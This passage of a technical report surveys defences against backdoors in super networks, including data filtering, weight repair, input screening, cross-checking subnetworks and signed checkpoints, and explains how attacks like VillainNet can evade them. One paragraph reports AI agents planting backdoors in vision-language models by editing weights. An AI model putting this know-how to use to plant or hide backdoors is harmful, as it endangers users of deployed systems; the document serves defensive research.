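The 97% figure assumes that false alarms on clean subnetworks are independent. Subnetworks of one super network share most of their weights, so a harmless feature that triggers a false alarm in one is likely to appear in others. In the extreme case, all 66 tests would give the same result and the chance of a false alarm would stay at 5%. If the subnetworks behaved like ten independent groups, the chance would be 40%. The true figure depends on the super network and the detector, and a defender could estimate it by testing many subnetworks of a super network known to be clean.

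The same overlap makes repeated alarms less informative. A test could flag twenty subnetworks because of one harmless quirk in the weights they share.

Shared weights don't affect the formula $1/q$ as long as the defender draws subnetworks at random and the detector recognises every revealing one. They do matter when the detector can miss a backdoor. The calculation with $d=0.8$ assumes that misses are independent, but the detector may fail because of the trigger, which is the same in every subnetwork. Neural Cleanse, for example, might miss a large patch each time. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods which search for a fixed pattern of pixels fail to detect triggers such as a change in an image's style. Against such a trigger, running a different kind of detector on a few subnetworks would help more than running the same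 one on hundreds.

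## Defences and the evidence for them

No known published study has tested a backdoor defence on a super network, though someone may have run a test that isn't widely known. Oygenblik and colleagues call for new defences designed for super networks but don't test any, and Georgia Tech repeated the call in January 2026. For now, the case for every defence rests on experiments with fixed networks or on reasoning about how super networks work.

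| Evidence | Defences |
|---|---|
| Tested on a super network with a backdoor | None known |
| Tested only on fixed networks | Filtering the training data; repairing the weights; merging models; screening inputs |
| No known test against a backdoor | Comparing the answers of two subnetworks; an approved list of subnetworks; recorded training |

### Robust super networks address a different attack

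The nearest published work is OATS, a method for training super networks that resist altered inputs, and its extension *SOLAR*. Both use adversarial training. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the program looks for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the loss, then trains on the original and altered images together:

$$\min_\theta\ (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 8/255}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y).$$

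The limit on $\delta$ prevents any pixel value from changing by more than 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. A higher $\lambda$ gives altered images more weight, and the user can adjust $\lambda$ after training to trade accuracy for robustness. SOLAR's separate output layers improved robustness by up to 7.71 points over OATS on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, its smallest subnetwork correctly classified 94.01% of ordinary images and 53.08% of altered ones.

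These figures apply to attacks that alter the input to a normally trained network. A backdoor attacker has already altered the network, and can use a trigger square that changes a few pixels by much more than 8. The SOLAR experiments did not test planted backdoors. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, notes the same limit in work on robust architecture search, which was also evaluated on inputs altered at run time.

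### Filtering the training data

An owner who trains the super network can try to remove poisoned images before training. Two methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, train a network on the suspect data and examine its *activations*, the numbers a late layer produces for each image. Among images labelled "speed limit", genuine speed-limit signs tend to produce similar activations, while stop signs with a trigger often form a separate group.

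Spectral signatures takes all the images with one label, finds the direction $v$ in which their activations vary most, and gives image $i$ the score

$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $h_i$ is its activation and $\bar h$ is the average. Suppose nine images lie at 1 along this direction and one lies at 6. The average is 1.5, so the nine score 0.25 each and the other scores 20.25. The owner removes the highest-scoring images and trains again. Activation clustering splits the activations for each label into two groups and treats a small, distinct group as suspicious.

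*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) clusters a network's predictions in a similar way. It tested the method on a fixed network that detects malicious internet traffic. The trigger, a value of 66 in a field that normally runs from 62 to 64, made the network classify malicious traffic as harmless. The method grouped the "harmless" predictions by how much each input field had contributed to them. One group contained 3,233 records, all with the value 66, and only three of the 38,642 records in the other group had that value. Removing weights that the backdoor relied on then eliminated most of its effect.

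The owner of a super network has to choose which subnetwork's activations to inspect. The choice probably matters little if an outsider poisoned only the data, because ordinary poisoning put the backdoor in virtually every subnetwork that Oygenblik and colleagues sampled. The largest subnetwork is convenient because once-for-all training begins with it, so an owner who found poison after that stage would have to repeat only 172.5 GPU hours of training instead of all 978.

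The choice of subnetwork matters more with VillainNet, which confines the backdoor to its target subnetwork. If the stored dataset contains the false labels, a subnetwork outside the target may be better to inspect. It still classifies a triggered stop sign as a stop sign, so the image should stand out among the speed-limit signs. The traffic method would need the target itself, because only the target would label triggered records "harmless".

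However, filtering offers little protection against VillainNet, because the attacker controls the training code, which could add the squares and false labels in memory and leave the stored images clean. Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint also never sees the poisoned images. Filtering could still catch an outsider who can only alter data.

### Repairing the weights

Repair suits an owner who has only a downloaded checkpoint, because most methods need just a small set of clean images. On fixed networks it can work very well. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a modified form of fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a *BadNets* backdoor on CIFAR-10 to 0.9%, with 93.2% clean accuracy. (The method is called super-fine-tuning, but has nothing to do with super networks.)

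Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, propose a two-stage repair that relies on the order of the neurons in a layer being arbitrary. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of two consecutive layers and $P$ is a matrix that reorders neurons, replacing $W_1$ with $PW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^\top$ leaves the network's output unchanged.

1. The program copies the backdoored network and reorders the copy's neurons to be as different from the original as possible. It then joins the two sets of weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, with a curve:

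$$\theta(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\theta_M+t^2\theta_B.$$

The defence trains only $\theta_M$, using clean images, so that networks along the curve from $\theta_A$ to $\theta_B$ classify those images well. Halfway along, the weights are $0.25\theta_A+0.5\theta_M+0.25\theta_B$. This mixes neurons that don't correspond to each other, which disrupts the response to the trigger, and training on clean images doesn't restore it.

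2. The network from the middle of the curve has lost some clean accuracy. The program lines its neurons up with those of the original network, trains a second curve between the two, and chooses a point that recovers accuracy without bringing back the backdoor.

An earlier method connected the backdoored network to a slightly fine-tuned copy of itself by a curve of intermediate networks. In an example with 5% poisoned data, the backdoor survived all along the curve because the two networks were too similar. Peng and colleagues report that their method performs about as well as the best existing repairs on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class version of ImageNet, including against small amounts of poison and triggers designed to evade defences. The defender needs the original training procedure and some clean data, and the method does not cover backdoors built into the architecture.

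Another approach merges models that have different backdoors. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025), four image classifiers had an average ASR of 92.6%. Combining modules from two of them lowered the average to between 10.2% and 21.4% in four of the pairings, and simply averaging their weights lowered it to between 10.2% and 26.4% in the same pairings. About 10% is normal for a clean model. The subnetworks of one super network can't serve as the two models, because swapping a layer they share would change nothing. The owner would need a second super network of the same design from a different source.

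### Why repairing one subnetwork may not repair the rest

Fine-tuning a subnetwork changes only the weights it uses. A backdoor stored in weights that only the largest subnetwork uses would therefore survive any amount of fine-tuning of the medium one.

Repairing one subnetwork could create a fault in another. In the possible mechanism described earlier, a trigger raises one channel by 4, and wider subnetworks cancel this with an extra channel that falls by 4. If an owner repairs the narrow subnetwork so that its channel no longer reacts, the extra channel still falls by 4 when the trigger appears. The wide subnetwork, which used to behave normally, then responds to the trigger.

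Pruning has a similar problem. A channel that only cancels a backdoor might be as inactive on clean images as one that causes it, so Fine-Pruning could remove the cancelling channel. The backdoor would then become active in the wide subnetwork, much as pruning activated the hidden backdoors that Tian and colleagues planted in fixed networks.

Distillation needs a teacher the owner can trust, but the usual teacher is the largest subnetwork, which may itself be the target of the attack. Even a clean teacher might not help if the owner has only clean images, since a backdoored subnetwork already makes the same predictions as the teacher on those images.

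The weight-symmetry repair would need changes to work on a whole super network. Reordering neurons leaves the largest subnetwork's output the same, but it can change the output of narrower ones, which use only the first channels in each layer. In the earlier three-row example, where the rows gave 2.0, 1.0 and −0.9, swapping the last two rows leaves the wide output at 2.1 but changes the narrow one from 3.0 to 1.1. An engineer could avoid this by reordering channels only within groups that every width setting keeps or drops together. That allows fewer reorderings, and nobody has tested whether they would disrupt a backdoor enough.

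A safer approach would be to fine-tune many subnetworks together, as in the original training. Ten epochs on ImageNet, with 625 steps per epoch and four subnetworks per step, would train 25,000 sampled subnetworks and take about 25 GPU hours at the speed Sahni and colleagues logged for their last stage. The sample would be a tiny fraction of the $2\times10^{19}$ subnetworks, but if the device used only 20, each could be trained about 1,250 times. The owner would then have to test all 20 again, because fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor.

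### Screening inputs on the active subnetwork

Run-time screening is meant to block triggered inputs, but it leaves the backdoor in place. It has to test the subnetwork that will classify the input, because the trigger may have no effect in the others. If STRIP tested ten blends of each image with other images, that subnetwork would have to run 11 times per image, once for the original and ten times for the blends. The extra computation could also make the selector switch subnetworks during the check, so the system would need to keep the same subnetwork until the check finished.

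Altering the image before classifying it takes less computation. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* includes results for ShrinkPad, which shrinks an image and pads the edges. ShrinkPad reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a *BadNets* backdoor from 96.3% to 14.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.5% to about 97.3%. Like *BadNets*, VillainNet uses a small square as its trigger, so ShrinkPad might work against it. But ShrinkPad had no effect on one of the other three backdoors, whose ASR stayed at 99.9%, and an attacker could choose a trigger that ShrinkPad doesn't stop.

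### Comparing two subnetworks

Unlike an ordinary network, a super network contains subnetworks that can be checked against each other. The device could run a second subnetwork on the same image and raise an alarm if the two answers differ. A backdoor confined to one of the two should make them disagree on triggered images. No known study has tested this defence, but the results in Oygenblik and colleagues' main comparison allow a rough estimate of how well it would work.

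Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the attack success rates in the active and reference subnetworks. Whatever the overlap between their errors, they must disagree on at least $A_1-A_2$ of the triggered images. On clean images, with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the disagreement rate $D$ satisfies

$$|a_1-a_2|\le D\le(1-a_1)+(1-a_2).$$

The two make nearly all the same mistakes at the lower limit and never make a mistake on the same image at the upper limit. The table applies these limits to the MobileNet-based network, with the backdoor in the active subnetwork.

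| Dataset | Active subnetwork | Reference | Minimum disagreement on triggered images | Disagreement on clean images | Extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Smallest | Largest | 70.9% | 0.3–11.9% | 362% |
| GTSRB | Medium | Smallest | 87.0% | 0–9.8% | 53% |
| GTSRB | Largest | Smallest | 77.4% | 0.3–10.9% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smallest | Largest | 88.0% | 1.7–27.1% | 362% |
| CIFAR-10 | Medium | Smallest | 88.4% | 2.5–30.5% | 53% |
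| CIFAR-10 | Largest | Smallest | 88.4% | 1.4–26.6% | 28% |

The check would catch most triggered images, but false alarms from ordinary errors could far outnumber the real ones. If a traffic-sign system saw 10,000 clean images and ten triggered ones, a 5% disagreement rate would produce 500 false alarms and about nine real ones. The true disagreement rate is probably well below the upper limit, because subnetworks share weights and usually a teacher, so many of their errors should coincide. The device could also ignore disagreements in which either subnetwork is unsure. Logging the disagreements would also help, because a backdoor like VillainNet's produces the same wrong label each time, while ordinary mistakes involve many labels.

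The delay would be worst when time or power is short, because the selector then uses the smallest subnetwork, and checking its answer against the largest takes more than four times the arithmetic of running the smallest alone. The increase in latency depends on the processor and on whether both subnetworks can run at once. Checking one frame in ten would reduce the average extra work to a tenth. If a triggered sign stayed in view for 30 frames and the device chose frames at random, the chance of checking none of them would be about 4%.

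The reference subnetwork must also be free of the backdoor. In the ResNet-based network on CIFAR-10, the attack on the Low subnetwork leaked almost completely into the smallest, so those two are guaranteed to disagree on only 0.5% of triggered images. The largest subnetwork would have been a much better reference. When the attack on the Higher subnetwork leaked into the largest, the smallest was the better choice. In both cases the better reference was the one further in size from the attacked subnetwork, but even that one is not independent, because any two subnetworks of a super network share some weights (*Subgraph Stationary Hardware-Software Inference Co-Design*, 2023).

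This check would miss a backdoor present in both subnetworks, so it would not detect ordinary poisoning. Testing any single subnetwork before deployment should catch that kind of backdoor. An attacker who knew which reference subnetwork the device used could try to put the backdoor in both, but choosing the reference at random would make this harder.

### Keeping the backdoor out

Preventive measures don't require anyone to recognise a backdoor, but each protects only some of the entry points. The GPU hours below are for training on ImageNet.

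| Measure | Entry points it closes | What stays open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the weights and the selector's table | Replacement of a published checkpoint; changes to stored files | Poison added before signing; changes in memory | Managing keys and checking files |
| Recording the training | Secret changes during super network training, if someone repeats the work | Poison in the original data | Up to 978 GPU hours for a full repeat |
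| Training one's own super network | Published checkpoint | Poisoned data, insiders and malware on the training servers | 493 to 978 GPU hours |
| Approved list of subnetworks | Selection of an untested subnetwork | Backdoors that tests of the listed subnetworks miss | Fewer choices; testing every entry |
| Extracting one subnetwork and retraining it from scratch | Super network training, published checkpoint and selector | Poisoned data; a harmful architecture; later changes on the device | Up to 172.5 GPU hours; lower accuracy; no switching |

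A signature should cover the normalisation values and the selector's table as well as the shared weights, since changing either can affect chosen subnetworks. The device also needs to check the weights after loading them, because Qi and colleagues altered the weights a program received without changing the file on disk. This check would be quick for the original once-for-all network, whose shared weights are only about 31 megabytes at full precision.

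Recent work suggests that tampering with a checkpoint may require less skill than it used to. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Bagchi (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors in vision-language models by editing the weights directly, with no training. The agents used Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and their backdoors had attack success rates of 93% to 100% on content moderation and 78% to 100% on reading text in images. A signature would expose such an edit if the attacker made it after the publisher signed the file. The models were not super networks, where the agents would also have to keep the backdoor out of other subnetworks.

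The software that prepares a network for a device needs protection too. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* warns that a compromised build system can reinsert a backdoor that someone has removed. It recommends reproducible builds, which let separate machines check that the same source produces the same file, and diverse double-compiling, which uses one compiler to check another. Neither method shows that the original architecture was safe, so the owner still has to inspect the graph. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* offers an automatic check with formal guarantees, but only for leaks between different users' requests.

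A training record would list the exact data, code, random seeds and intermediate checkpoints, so another team could repeat one stage and compare the result. The shortest stage in Sahni and colleagues' log took only 46.6 GPU hours. VillainNet's poisoned fine-tuning would appear as an unexplained extra step, or as a final checkpoint that can't be reproduced from the previous one. Processors can round numbers slightly differently, which can make two untampered runs diverge, so the comparison would have to allow some differences, and a careful attacker might exploit that allowance.

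An owner who trains the super network keeps outsiders from controlling the training. *Weight subcloning* (2023) explains that this takes longer than training an ordinary network because the training time has to be divided among the sampled subnetworks. Nobody has shown that an outsider who can only poison the data can confine a backdoor to a few subnetworks. The owner should still check the labels in the search data, since Coalson and colleagues found that wrong labels alone can lead DARTS to a worse architecture.

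Using an approved list of subnetworks may reduce accuracy very little, since CompOFA used only 243 subnetworks and lost no accuracy at the speeds tested. The program that loads a subnetwork should enforce the list, so that a compromised selector can't get any other subnetwork loaded. The owner can also delete weights that no approved subnetwork uses, which saves memory and prevents a later change to the list from activating a backdoor stored in them.

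Retraining an extracted subnetwork from new random weights on trusted data is the only measure here that is certain to remove whatever an attacker put in the old weights. It suits a product that needs one fixed size. Retraining 20 sizes could take up to 3,450 GPU hours, more than three times as many as training the whole super network, and the device would have to store 20 sets of weights.
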